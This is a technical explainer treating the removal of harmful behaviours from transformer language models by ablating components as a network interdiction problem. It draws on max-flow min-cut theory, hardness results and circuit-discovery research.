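# Removing harmful computation from neural networks as a network interdiction problem

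## Removing a behaviour from a neural network by cutting its parts

In operations research, network interdiction is the problem of choosing which parts of a network to disable, on a limited budget, so that as little as possible gets through. Researchers first studied it for railways and have since applied it to drug smuggling and the spread of infection in hospitals.

A neural network is also a network, made up of many small computations that pass numbers to one another. AI safety researchers sometimes try to remove an unwanted behaviour from a trained model by disabling some of those computations. When a language model produces abuse or instructions for making a weapon, some of its parts contribute more than others. Finding those parts and disabling them may stop the behaviour while keeping the rest of the model useful. This looks like an interdiction problem in which the harmful behaviour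 is the traffic. Whether the mathematics of interdiction is reliable here depends on how models compute.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the last word can use information from a word twenty places back. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

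Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now standard picture of how these pieces connect. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. If $h_0$ is the vector for the input, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

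where $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ the output of its MLP layer. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read.)

Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term of its input. So nearly every earlier part of the model has an edge to every later one.

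*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) represents GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, as a dense graph with 158 nodes. The nodes are the 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), the 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. Connecting every pair of nodes would give 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 edges. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot receive one another's output, which removes 66 pairs per layer, or 792 in all, and leaves 11,611 edges.

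The number of edges depends on how the graph is drawn as well as on the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives GPT-2 only 2,041 edges, because it treats each attention layer as a single reader of the residual stream but each head as a separate writer. Counted the same way, Alibaba's four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B has 43,993. A finer graph can split each head into the steps that determine where it attends and what it copies. Li and colleagues note that every addition and multiplication could even have its own node. All of these graphs describe the computation correctly, but "the smallest set of edges that stops the behaviour" means something different in each, and in a coarse graph a cut can look small even though it removes a great deal of computation.

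Here, a component is any part of the model that an engineer can remove by itself: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron (a unit inside an MLP layer), an edge, or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted combination of the numbers in the stream). The model's computational graph shows its components and the signals between them.

### Behaviours and circuits

"Toxicity" and "deception" are too vague to test in an experiment, so researchers define a behaviour by a set of inputs on which the model does the unwanted thing and a score for how strongly it does it. The workflow in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts with a set of prompts and a metric. Li and colleagues define a behaviour as a distribution of inputs on which the model's loss, the usual measure of its prediction error, falls below some threshold. By this definition,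 toxic writing is the toxic text that the model predicts well.

The definition is weak in practice because engineers only ever have a sample of the inputs, and some inputs, such as jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), are hard to collect. A removal that works on every prompt in the sample may still leave the behaviour intact on other prompts.

A circuit is a set of components that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The best-known example comes from two-layer transformers with no MLP layers, where two kinds of attention head are enough to predict C after the sequence A B C A B. One kind records at each position which token came just before it. The other, called an induction head, uses this record to find the position after the earlier B and copies the C from there.

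Many authors use "circuit" more loosely, for any subgraph that contributes to a behaviour. This hides the distinction between sufficient and necessary circuits, on which interdiction depends. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a test for each in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Disrupting everything except the circuit tests whether it is sufficient, and disrupting only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. If a model has two separate circuits for the same behaviour, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour.

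Li and colleagues picture the model with computation running upwards. A sufficient set of edges then contains a vertical path from input to output, and a necessary set is a horizontal cut across the circuit. Most of the circuit literature has looked for vertical paths. Stopping a behaviour requires the horizontal cut, which a complete map of one path does not provide.

### What it means to remove a component

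Ablating a component means replacing its output and seeing what changes. The experimenter has to supply some replacement value, because later parts of the model will still add up their inputs and a transformer has no special value that means "nothing here". There are three common choices for this value.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero, on the assumption that zero is a neutral value for the components that read it.
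- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, on the assumption that the average is the best guess available to a reader who has lost the true value.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component produced on a different input, on the assumption that a value the model really does produce will disturb the later components least.

Each of these assumptions can fail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects to the first because nothing in training gives zero a neutral meaning. If a component's output is normally far from zero, setting it to zero can send a strong and unusual signal. Mean ablation avoids this problem but removes less. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation leaves the average in place, so any contribution the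 average makes to a harmful behaviour survives. Resampling brings in information about the wrong input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a version in which that other input is drawn independently at random. Researchers can instead choose a matched prompt that differs in one detail, but then the ablation removes little beyond the component's response to that detail.

The choice of ablation matters more for some measurements than for others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested sets of components that a new method had identified as responsible for a model's predictions. When the experimenters kept only those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation and in 3 percent under resampling. When they replaced the identified components and kept the others, results under the three kinds of ablation differed by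 only seven points. Interdiction relies on the second kind of measurement, so this is mildly reassuring, although results from one method are limited evidence.

An engineer can also ablate a single edge, which is more precise than removing a whole head. This matters because a single head often serves several purposes. Suppose a head in layer 2 feeds both an MLP in layer 5 and a head in layer 9. To cut only the connection to the layer-9 head, the engineer changes the layer-2 head's term in the layer-9 head's input sum and leaves it unchanged in every other sum, so the MLP still receives the original signal.

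### The railway study

The word "interdiction" comes from air power. In October 1955 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, produced a secret study of the railways of the western Soviet Union and its satellites, *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (Harris and Ross, 1955). Ted Harris was a mathematician, and Frank Ross was a retired general who had run the US Army's Transportation Corps in Europe. They used "interdiction" to mean the interruption of railway movement by any form of air power, and they wanted to tell a commander quickly how a plan of attack would affect the enemy's ability to move supplies.

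They also had to decide how to draw the graph. Treating every junction as a node made the network too detailed to work with, so they instead used railway operating divisions, the administrative districts that ran the trains. The result had 44 nodes and 105 links, each with an estimated daily capacity. This network could carry at most 163,000 tons a day from the Soviet Union to its destinations in Eastern Europe. They also found a line across the map whose links had the same combined capacity, and marked it "the bottleneck". All the freight had to cross that line, so no timetable could deliver more. With destinations in Germany instead, the limit dropped to 152,000 tons and the bottleneck moved to the river Oder. A cut therefore depends on the chosen origins and destinations, much as a removal from a model is always relative to a particular set of prompts.

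Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, also at RAND, built the theory of network flows on this problem. Accounts differ slightly on what they took from the study. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2018), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, write that Ford and Fulkerson cited it as motivation for the minimum cut problem, which is finding the set of links with the least total capacity whose removal separates origin from destination. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, quotes them on the maximum flow problem, which is finding the most that a network can carry. Schrijver, who got the Pentagon to declassify the study in 1999, adds that Harris and Ross themselves were looking for a minimum cut.

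Two passages in the study bear directly on neural networks. In the first, Harris and Ross pointed out that an attacker could cut every through line in a railway and traffic might still get through by switching between the surviving pieces. They were objecting to specialists of the time, who tended to view a railway as a bundle of separate through lines. In the second, they warned that the surviving pieces may carry more after an attack than before it. In their example, two towns have a direct line that carries 30 trains a day and a detour that carries 10. If the direct line is bombed, the railway might well push 15 to 18 trains a day along the detour, because the terminals at both ends can handle 40. The defenders can also repair the track or build a bypass, given time and materials.

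### From railways to models

Later work turned this into a formal problem in which removing each link uses a set amount of the attacker's fixed budget. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) covers the many variants. A large share of them are two-player games in which the attacker, called the interdictor, moves first, and a follower then chooses its best option in the remaining network. These terms apply to a neural network as follows.

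| Term | On the railway | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Military freight | The unwanted behaviour |
| Network | Divisions and the links between them | Components and the signals between them |
| Route | A way through from origin to destination | A minimal set of components that can carry the behaviour without the others |
| Cut | Links whose loss stops all traffic | Components whose removal stops every route |
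| Interdictor | The air force | The safety engineer |
| Cost | The effort of the attack | Utility loss, the fall in useful performance |
| Follower | Railway staff who reroute and repair | The rest of the model, or whoever trains it further |

This table is an analogy, and some rows are looser than others. Freight sent down one line is not available to another, whereas any number of later components can read the same signal from the residual stream. The follower is also a loose match. While a model processes a prompt, later components receive altered inputs and produce altered outputs, which sometimes happen to restore the behaviour, but nothing inside the model decides to reroute. A person who retrains the model to restore the behaviour is a follower in the full sense, with aims and a budget.

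The comparison raises three questions. The first is how redundancy, the existence of several routes, affects how much must be cut. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that when two components do the same job, removing either has little effect, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together. The second is who or what reroutes after a cut. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) lists several known mechanisms of self-repair, in which a model partly recovers a behaviour within the same run. Relearning, the return of a behaviour through further training, is a separate threat. The third is when a small cut is enough. Li and colleagues reduced toxic output from GPT-2 Small, without eliminating it, by ablating 12 of its 11,611 edges, so a small cut can partly remove some behaviours.

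No paper up to November 2026 appears to state the whole problem as network interdiction. *Circuit Breaking* comes closest. It cuts edges in a graph, penalises cutting too many, and requires the model to keep its other abilities, but it doesn't use flow theory and has no follower who responds to the cut. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a defence against people who strip the refusals out of a published model, does have a follower. A defender edits the weights, and an attacker then picks the best response that keeps the model capable, but there is no graph to cut. The theorems therefore come from mathematicians who studied graphs with fixed capacities, while the findings come from experiments on particular models, so each application of a theorem to a model needs its own evidence.

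## The network interdiction problem

The network in an interdiction problem has a source $s$, where traffic enters, a sink $t$, where it arrives, and edges that connect the nodes in between. Each edge $e$ has a capacity $u(e)$, the most traffic it can carry, and a removal cost $c(e)$. The interdictor has a budget $B$ and removes a set $R$ of edges whose total cost $c(R)$ is at most $B$. The follower then sends as much traffic as possible through the remaining network, and the interdictor wants that amount to be small:

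$$\min_{R \subseteq E,\; c(R)\le B}\ \mathrm{maxflow}(G - R).$$

$G - R$ is the network $G$ without the edges in $R$, and maxflow is the value of its largest flow. A flow assigns each edge an amount of traffic no greater than the edge's capacity, and the traffic entering each node other than $s$ and $t$ equals the traffic leaving it.

The same formula covers the removal of nodes if each node becomes an entrance and an exit joined by a single edge with the node's capacity and cost. Deleting that edge deletes the node.

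It isn't clear that a language model's edges have capacities, so the theorems below apply to models only by analogy.

### The price of a full cut

Stopping all the traffic is the easy case. Any boundary with $s$ on one side and $t$ on the other defines a cut, which is the set of edges that cross from the $s$ side to the $t$ side. The capacity of the cut is the total capacity of those edges. All traffic has to cross the boundary, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest cut capacity.

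The proof starts with a maximum flow and the set of nodes that extra traffic could still reach from $s$, either along edges with spare capacity or by cancelling traffic that runs the other way. The sink can't be in this set, because then the flow could grow. Every edge that leads out of the set must be full, and every edge that leads back in must be empty. The flow out of the set therefore equals the total capacity of the edges leaving it. This is why the capacity of the bottleneck on Harris and Ross's map equalled the most that the railways could deliver.

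Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, is the case in which every edge has capacity 1. The largest flow is then the largest number of routes from $s$ to $t$ that share no edge, and it equals the smallest number of edges whose removal separates $s$ from $t$. A corresponding version holds for nodes.

The lowest total removal cost of any full cut equals the largest flow that the network could carry if each edge's capacity were its removal cost. Computers can solve maximum flow problems in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Finding a full cut with the lowest removal cost is therefore practical even in large networks.

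Redundancy puts a floor under this price. Suppose that $k$ routes $P_1, \dots, P_k$ have no component in common. A full cut $R$ must include at least one component from each route, and no component can count for two of them. If costs add up, then

$$c(R)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \min_{e \in P_i} c(e).$$

Suppose there are three disjoint routes, and the smallest utility loss from removing one component is 2 on the first, 3 on the second and 4 on the third. A full cut must remove at least one component from each route, so it loses at least 9 in total. An engineer who has found only some of the routes still has a valid lower bound, since undiscovered routes can only raise it. The argument also works for disjoint sets of components that aren't paths, as long as the cut must remove at least one component from each set. It assumes that the total utility loss is the sum of the losses from removing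 each component, which may not be true.

### A worked example

Suppose nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ carry 5, 3 and 2 units of traffic from the source. All three feed a node $m$, which leads to the sink, so 10 units get through. Removing $a$ or $b$ takes 2 units of resource each, removing $c$ takes 6 and removing $m$ takes 7.

The interdictor has two ways to stop everything without waste. It can remove $m$, which takes 7 units of budget, or $a$, $b$ and $c$, which together take 10. Removing $m$ alone is therefore the full cut that needs the least budget. The best plan changes with the budget as follows.

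| Budget | Best plan | Flow left |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Remove nothing | 10 |
| 2 to less than 4 | Remove $a$ | 5 |
| 4 to less than 7 | Remove $a$ and $b$ | 2 |
| 7 or more | Remove $m$ | 0 |

With a budget of 4, the best plan removes $a$ and $b$ and leaves 2 units of flow. Neither $a$ nor $b$ is in the full cut that requires the smallest budget. Suppose the interdictor carries out this plan and later receives another 3. The total of 7 would have been enough to remove $m$ at the start, but 3 is now too little to remove either $m$ or $c$. Stopping the remaining flow requires 6 beyond the original 4, for a total of 10.

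Chestnut and Zenklusen state that removing a full cut is optimal if one fits within the budget, but that if none does, the best plan may be unrelated to the full cut that needs the smallest budget. The best partial cut therefore need not be a step towards that full cut.

Engineers who reduce harmful output by 80 percent by ablating a few components may still have most of the work left to do. In the example, removing $a$ and $b$ blocks 80 percent of the traffic, but completing the cut from there has a removal cost of 6, compared with 7 for a full cut from scratch. Whether real models behave like this depends on whether they have a shared component like $m$ with a high removal cost, which the theorem does not establish.

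The example also shows that the disjoint-routes floor can be lower than the true minimum cost. Every route passes through $m$, so no two routes are disjoint, and the best floor comes from the single route through $c$ and $m$. The lower of the two components' costs is 6, while the true minimum is 7. The flow calculation gives 7 because, with costs as capacities, 10 units could reach $m$ but only 7 could pass through it.

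Partial and full cuts don't conflict when all edges have the same capacity and the same removal cost. The best plan is then to remove as many edges of the smallest cut as the budget allows, and each removal brings the network closer to a full cut. They conflict in the example because the removal cost per unit of traffic ranges from 0.4 for $a$ to 3 for $c$.

### Why partial cuts are hard to plan

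Chestnut and Zenklusen credit Phillips, who studied the problem in 1993, with a useful observation: some best plan always consists of edges from a single cut. To see why, take any best plan and find the smallest cut in the network that remains. The capacity of that cut determines how much traffic gets through. Any removed edge that doesn't cross the same boundary made no difference, so the interdictor could have left it alone. The best result is therefore

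$$\min_{C}\Big[\,u(C) - \max_{R \subseteq C,\; c(R) \le B} u(R)\Big],$$

where $C$ ranges over all cuts of the original network.

Once the interdictor has chosen a cut, deciding what to remove from it is a knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable items that fit within a spending limit. In the example, the cut $\{a,b,c\}$ has capacity 10, and a budget of 4 is enough to remove 8 of it. The cut $\{m\}$ also has capacity 10, but the same budget can't remove any of it. So the best plan belongs to a cut, but not to the cheapest one.

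Choosing the cut is the hardest part. Every node other than the source and the sink can go on either side of the boundary, so a graph with 158 nodes, like Li and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small, has $2^{156}$ possible boundaries. An algorithm can find the minimum full cut without checking them one by one. Finding the best partial cut is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

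Interdiction is strongly NP-hard, so unlike knapsack and some other NP-hard problems, it stays difficult even when the numbers in it are small. The operations researcher R. K. Wood proved this in 1993, according to *Protection of Flows under Targeted Attacks* (Matuschke, McCormick and colleagues, 2016). The result holds even if removing any edge uses the same amount of the interdictor's budget and the interdictor may remove a fraction of an edge's capacity for the same fraction of that amount. Turning components down instead of deleting them would therefore not make the general problem easy.

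Planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat surface with no crossing edges, are an exception. Phillips found a polynomial-time method for them that gets as close to the best plan as the user likes. A railway map may be nearly planar, but a transformer's graph is far from it. The GPT-2 Small graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, while a planar graph with 158 nodes has at most 468 edges.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

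Chestnut and Zenklusen linked interdiction to the Densest $k$-Subgraph problem, showing that even a plan nearly as good as the best one may be too hard to compute in general. In Densest $k$-Subgraph, one picks $k$ people from a group so that as many pairs of them as possible are friends.

They turn the group into a flow network. Each person gets a node that receives one unit of traffic from $s$ along an edge that the interdictor can't remove. Each friendship gets a node with an edge to $t$, and each person's node has an edge to the node of every friendship that person is in. All edges except those leaving $s$ have unlimited capacity, and removing one takes one unit of the interdictor's budget.

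To stop one person's unit of traffic, the interdictor has to close off every friendship that person has. If two blocked people are friends, a single removal between their friendship and $t$ closes it for both. The interdictor therefore makes one removal for each friendship that involves at least one blocked person, and the remaining flow equals the number of unblocked people. The friendships left open are all among unblocked people, so the best plan on a limited budget leaves a small group with many friendships inside it. Densest $k$-Subgraph is the problem of finding such a group. Choosing whom to block is hard because blocking one person reduces the number of removals needed to block that person's friends.

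If an interdiction algorithm always comes within a factor $\alpha(n)$ of the best plan on networks with $n$ nodes, this construction turns it into an algorithm for Densest $k$-Subgraph with a factor of $2\alpha(n^2)^2$. A very good approximation for interdiction would therefore give a very good one for Densest $k$-Subgraph. When Chestnut and Zenklusen wrote, the best known factor for that problem was about $n^{1/4}$.

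The evidence that dense groups are hard to find became weaker in 2026. In May, Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026) pointed out in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* that nobody had proved it NP-hard to come within even a factor of 1.001 of the best answer. The case for hardness relied on unproved hypotheses about other problems. One concerned finding a hidden clique (a group in which everyone is friends) in a random graph, another concerned random logic formulas, and a third was the exponential-time hypothesis, that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

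In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis with a computer-checked proof (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In July, *Approximation Algorithms for Matroidal Prerequisite Systems* (2026) had used a stronger version of the hypothesis to rule out any approximation factor that grows more slowly than every power of $n$, and that argument no longer works. OpenAI's algorithm is still much slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't refute the hypotheses about hidden cliques and random formulas. Interdiction is still NP-hard, because that result doesn't depend on any of these hypotheses.

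Chestnut and Zenklusen also gave the first algorithm with a guarantee for the general problem. It ranks edges by how much capacity is removed per unit of budget. For every possible dividing line in the ranking, it looks for the cut among the edges above the line that uses the least budget. Its plan leaves at most $2(n-1)$ times as much flow as the best plan. This guarantee is very weak. For an undirected network with $n = 158$ nodes, the factor is 314, so if the best plan left 1 percent of the traffic, the algorithm's plan could leave all of it.

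Small budgets allow a better guarantee. Matuschke and colleagues report that two research groups independently found methods with a factor of $B + 1$ when each removal uses one unit of the budget $B$. Li and colleagues ablated 12 edges to reduce toxic output, and for a plan with that many removals the factor would be 13.

Another approach lets the algorithm overspend. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2018), in *Interdicting Structured Combinatorial Optimization Problems with {0,1}-Objectives*, describe a method by Burch and colleagues and extend it to many other interdiction problems. The user picks a number $\alpha > 0$, and the algorithm returns one of two things:

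- a plan within the budget that leaves at most $1 + \alpha$ times the flow that the best plan leaves; or
- a plan that does at least as well as the best plan but may exceed the budget by a factor of up to $1 + 1/\alpha$.

The user can't choose which of these the method returns, so researchers call it a pseudo-approximation. The method first solves an easier version of the problem that allows mixtures of plans. The solution mixes two ordinary plans, one under the budget and one over it. In the worked example with a budget of 6, one plan removes $a$ and $b$, which uses 4 and leaves 2 units of flow, and the other removes $m$, which uses 7 and leaves no flow. In a model, the budget is the utility loss that the engineer will accept, so exceeding it means damaging the model more than the engineer agreed to.

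These guarantees all concern the traffic that remains. For the amount of traffic blocked, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP. Chestnut and Zenklusen proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given budget can reduce the maximum flow at all. In a network with plenty of spare capacity, most small removals don't reduce the flow, and the few that do can be very hard to find.

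### Who moves first

In ordinary interdiction, the follower sees which edges have been removed before choosing routes. The maximum robust flow problem reverses this order. The follower first commits to an amount of traffic on each route, then the interdictor removes $k$ edges, and all traffic on routes that use those edges is lost. The follower tries to maximize the traffic that survives the worst removal.

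The order can make a large difference. One of a family of networks in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) has a hundred edges of capacity 1 from $s$ to a middle node and two edges of unlimited capacity from there to $t$. The interdictor can remove one edge.

If the follower sees the removal, removing a wide edge achieves nothing, because all the traffic moves to the other one. The interdictor's best move is to remove a narrow edge, which leaves 99 units. If the follower must commit first, the safest choice is to send 50 units over each wide edge, and the interdictor then destroys 50.

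An interdictor who has to move first can reduce the flow to 50, on average, by tossing a coin to decide which wide edge to remove. This works even if the follower knows the odds, provided the follower doesn't know the result. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that, in general, choosing removals at random with the best odds reduces the flow, on average, by exactly as much as seeing the follower's routes in advance. They also showed that with $k$ removals, randomising can reduce the remaining flow by a factor of at most $k + 1$. In an intermediate case they considered, the follower fixes the amount on each edge beforehand but can redirect traffic at junctions within those amounts. The surviving flow then lies between the values for full rerouting and for none.

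By analogy, a permanent ablation is a removal that the follower can see. Someone who retrains the ablated model can adapt fully to the damage. During a single run, the rest of the model may also adapt, but only experiments can show whether it does and how much. Ablating a different random set of components on every run would correspond to randomised interdiction.

Maximum robust flow is easy when the interdictor can remove only one edge, because the worst loss is then the load on the busiest edge. The follower can limit the load on every edge to $\theta$ and choose the $\theta$ that maximizes the total flow minus $\theta$. With two removals, the loss also depends on whether the same routes use both edges. If two edges carry 5 units each, removing both loses 10 units when they serve different routes, but only 5 when they serve the same routes.

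Du and Chandrasekaran published a proof in 2007 that the two-edge case is NP-hard, and Bertsimas and colleagues relied on it. Disser and Matuschke (2017), in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, showed that the proof was wrong because every network in it could be cut completely by removing two edges, which made the answer always zero. Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, proved that the problem is NP-hard for every fixed number of removals from two upwards.

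The same result applies to randomised interdiction. In ordinary interdiction, by contrast, a computer can try every set of removals if their number is fixed and the follower sees them. The GPT-2 Small graph has about 67 million pairs of edges, which is manageable, but about $10^{40}$ sets of 12 edges, so trying every set is practical only when the number of removals is very small. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) proves that the problem becomes harder still if the follower can protect edges in advance.

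### What hardness does not show about a particular model

NP-hardness is about the worst cases in an infinite family of networks. A trained model is a single network of fixed size, and these theorems don't rule out that its best partial cut is easy to find. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) makes the general point that modern software often solves practical instances of NP-complete problems, or comes close, which would make a hardness proof a reason to try other methods.

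For interdiction, one standard method uses the max-flow min-cut theorem to replace the follower's problem with a choice of cut. Smith and Song cover this family of techniques in their survey. The whole problem then becomes a single minimisation:

$$\min \sum_{e} u(e)\,\beta_e \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta_e + \gamma_e \ge z_v - z_w \ \text{ for each edge } e=(v,w),\qquad \sum_e c(e)\,\gamma_e \le B,$$

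with $z_s = 1$, $z_t = 0$ and every variable equal to 0 or 1. Here $z_v$ is 1 if node $v$ is on the source side of the boundary. Any edge that crosses to the sink side must either be paid for ($\gamma_e = 1$) or count towards the surviving flow ($\beta_e = 1$). For the GPT-2 Small graph, this gives about 23,000 yes-or-no variables. General-purpose solvers can attempt a problem of that size, although how long they take depends on the capacities and costs.

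The networks in the hardness proofs are also unusual. In Chestnut and Zenklusen's construction, every cost and capacity is either 1 or unlimited, and the arrangement of the edges encodes a puzzle about friendships. The theorems don't show whether training produces components that overlap in a similarly awkward way.

How hard a cut is to find is also separate from how much it costs. The worked example is small enough to solve by hand, but even its lowest-cost full cut has a high cost. In a network that encodes a difficult friendship puzzle, an effective, low-cost partial cut may exist that no practical algorithm can find. A failed search for a low-cost partial cut is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. For full cuts, the flow calculation gives the exact minimum cost, so further searching cannot find a lower one.

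All of this assumes that the interdictor knows the network. Police trying to disrupt drug trafficking usually don't, so *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) simulates many plausible networks and looks for removals that work well across them. An engineer working on a language model can read off every connection but has to estimate from ablations how much of a behaviour each one carries. Those estimates can be misleading. In the network with a hundred narrow edges and two wide ones, ablating either wide edge alone has no effect on the maximum flow, but ablating both reduces it to zero.

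## What counts as a route and a cut inside a model

The max-flow min-cut theorem assumes that all the traffic entering a junction also leaves it. This isn't true of signals in a transformer. Every later component can read a head's whole output from the residual stream, so one signal becomes many copies. Components also combine signals. An attention head compares a vector from one position with vectors from others to determine what to copy, so two earlier signals may affect its output only when both are present. Signals can cancel too. If one head adds 3 to the stream in some direction and another subtracts 3, later components receive no net contribution from them in that direction, even though both heads were active.

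The theory is still right that disconnecting the input from the output stops all information about the prompt from getting through, whatever the components compute. In Li and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small, this takes 157 edges. Removing the input node's 157 edges is enough. Removing fewer would leave a path open, because the direct path and the paths through each of the 156 components have no edges in common. But this cut stops everything the model does, and reducing one behaviour doesn't require it. Toxic output fell when Li and colleagues ablated only 12 edges, far too few to disconnect the input from the output.

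The max-flow min-cut theorem can fail after a small change to ordinary network traffic, such as requiring some node to process each packet on its way to the destination. Zhang, Lee and Modiano (2019) studied computer networks with this requirement in *On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks*. In one example, packets must cross the same link twice, once before processing and once after. The link has capacity 2, so only 1 unit gets through, but stopping the flow means removing 2 units of capacity. They proved that the minimum cut in such networks is at most twice the maximum flow, and that finding the minimum cut is NP-hard once more than one node can process packets.

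### Maximum flow on attention

Some researchers compute maximum flows in transformers for another purpose, to estimate how much each input token contributed to the output. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) builds on a 2020 method by Abnar and Zuidema that treats attention weights as capacities. Its graph has a node for each token at each level of the model, plus a source and a sink, so a 20-token text in a model with 12 attention layers gives 262 nodes. The capacity between two positions in adjacent layers is the attention weight, averaged over the layer's heads. Other versions use the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, or the weight times the gradient, and set negative values to zero. The method then finds the maximum flow between the output and the input tokens, and each token's score is the flow through it.

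This shows which words mattered, but it would be a poor guide to removals, because averaging over heads hides which head was responsible, the MLP layers have no edges of their own, and dropping negative gradients hides cancellation. The capacities also describe the intact model, and a removal can change them. Each position's attention weights add up to 1, so blocking attention to one token before the weights are normalised raises the weights on the other tokens.

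Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also found that the maximum flow is often not unique. The same total can be routed in many ways, and each gives the tokens different scores. They add a penalty term that singles out one flow and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a total among contributors. An interdictor doesn't need a unique flow, because every maximum flow has the same value, which is also the value of the minimum cut.

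### Behaviour as a true-or-false function

A better translation leaves out flow and considers only whether the behaviour still occurs when some components are ablated. Let $G$ be the set of all components and $S$ the set left intact. For a fixed set of prompts and a fixed kind of ablation, define $F(S)=1$ if the behaviour's score stays above a chosen threshold, and $F(S)=0$ otherwise. $F$ therefore depends on the prompts, the threshold and the kind of ablation. Because it takes only two values, it doesn't capture graded responses, such as a harmful output that falls by half.

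Suppose that four components matter, and that the behaviour needs $m$ together with either $p$ or both $q$ and $r$:

$$F = m \wedge \big(p \vee (q \wedge r)\big).$$

The routes are $\{m,p\}$ and $\{m,q,r\}$, because each is enough to produce the behaviour and neither contains an unnecessary component. The minimal cuts are $\{m\}$, $\{p,q\}$ and $\{p,r\}$. The set $\{m,p\}$ is also a cut, but it isn't minimal because removing $m$ alone stops the behaviour.

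Each of these cuts shares at least one component with each route. This is true whenever $F$ is monotone, meaning that restoring a component never stops the behaviour. The behaviour then persists after a removal exactly when the remaining components include a whole route. A set is therefore a cut exactly when it contains at least one component from every route. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set, so the minimal cuts are the minimal hitting sets of the routes.

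We can also recover the routes from the cuts. Any set that hits all three cuts in the example must include $m$ and either $p$ or both $q$ and $r$, and these two combinations are the two routes.

In a flow network, the routes are paths. A model can have other collections of routes, including some that no network of paths could produce. Suppose that any two of three heads are enough for a behaviour. Each pair is then a route, and any two pairs share a head, so the disjoint-routes floor is one head. But removing one head leaves a working pair, so the cut takes two. Menger's theorem rules out such a gap when the routes are paths and all components have equal weight. If any three of five heads are enough, the floor is still one head, but the cut takes three. The gap grows without limit as the number of heads rises in this pattern, whereas Zhang and colleagues proved a limit of a factor of two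 for computer networks. The floor is still valid in a model, but it may be far below the size of the cut.

### Blocking sets and the duality theorem

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved this duality for circuits in neural networks. They start from faithfulness, which means that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's:

$$\big\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=\alpha) - f_G(z)\big\| \le \delta.$$

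Here $f_G(z)$ is the full model's output on input $z$, and $f_C$ is the output when the components outside the circuit $C$ are set to the replacement values $\alpha$. The tolerance $\delta$ limits how far apart the two outputs may be.

A blocking set is a set of components that shares at least one component with every faithful circuit. If faithfulness is monotone, the blocking sets are exactly the sets whose removal makes the full model unfaithful to its original output. Hadad and colleagues proved that the smallest set that overlaps every blocking set is then the smallest faithful circuit. They also proved that the smallest set that overlaps every faithful circuit is the smallest blocking set.

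Removing a blocking set changes the model's output by more than $\delta$, but the change could make the output more harmful, so a blocking set isn't quite a cut in the safety sense. However, the proof works for any monotone true-or-false property, which means "still produces the harmful output" can replace "stays close to the original".

Their algorithm uses the duality to look for small circuits. It tests small sets of components, starting with single components, and records each set whose removal breaks faithfulness. It then computes the smallest set that includes at least one component from every recorded set. If that set is a faithful circuit, it is the smallest possible. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and the algorithm goes on to test larger sets.

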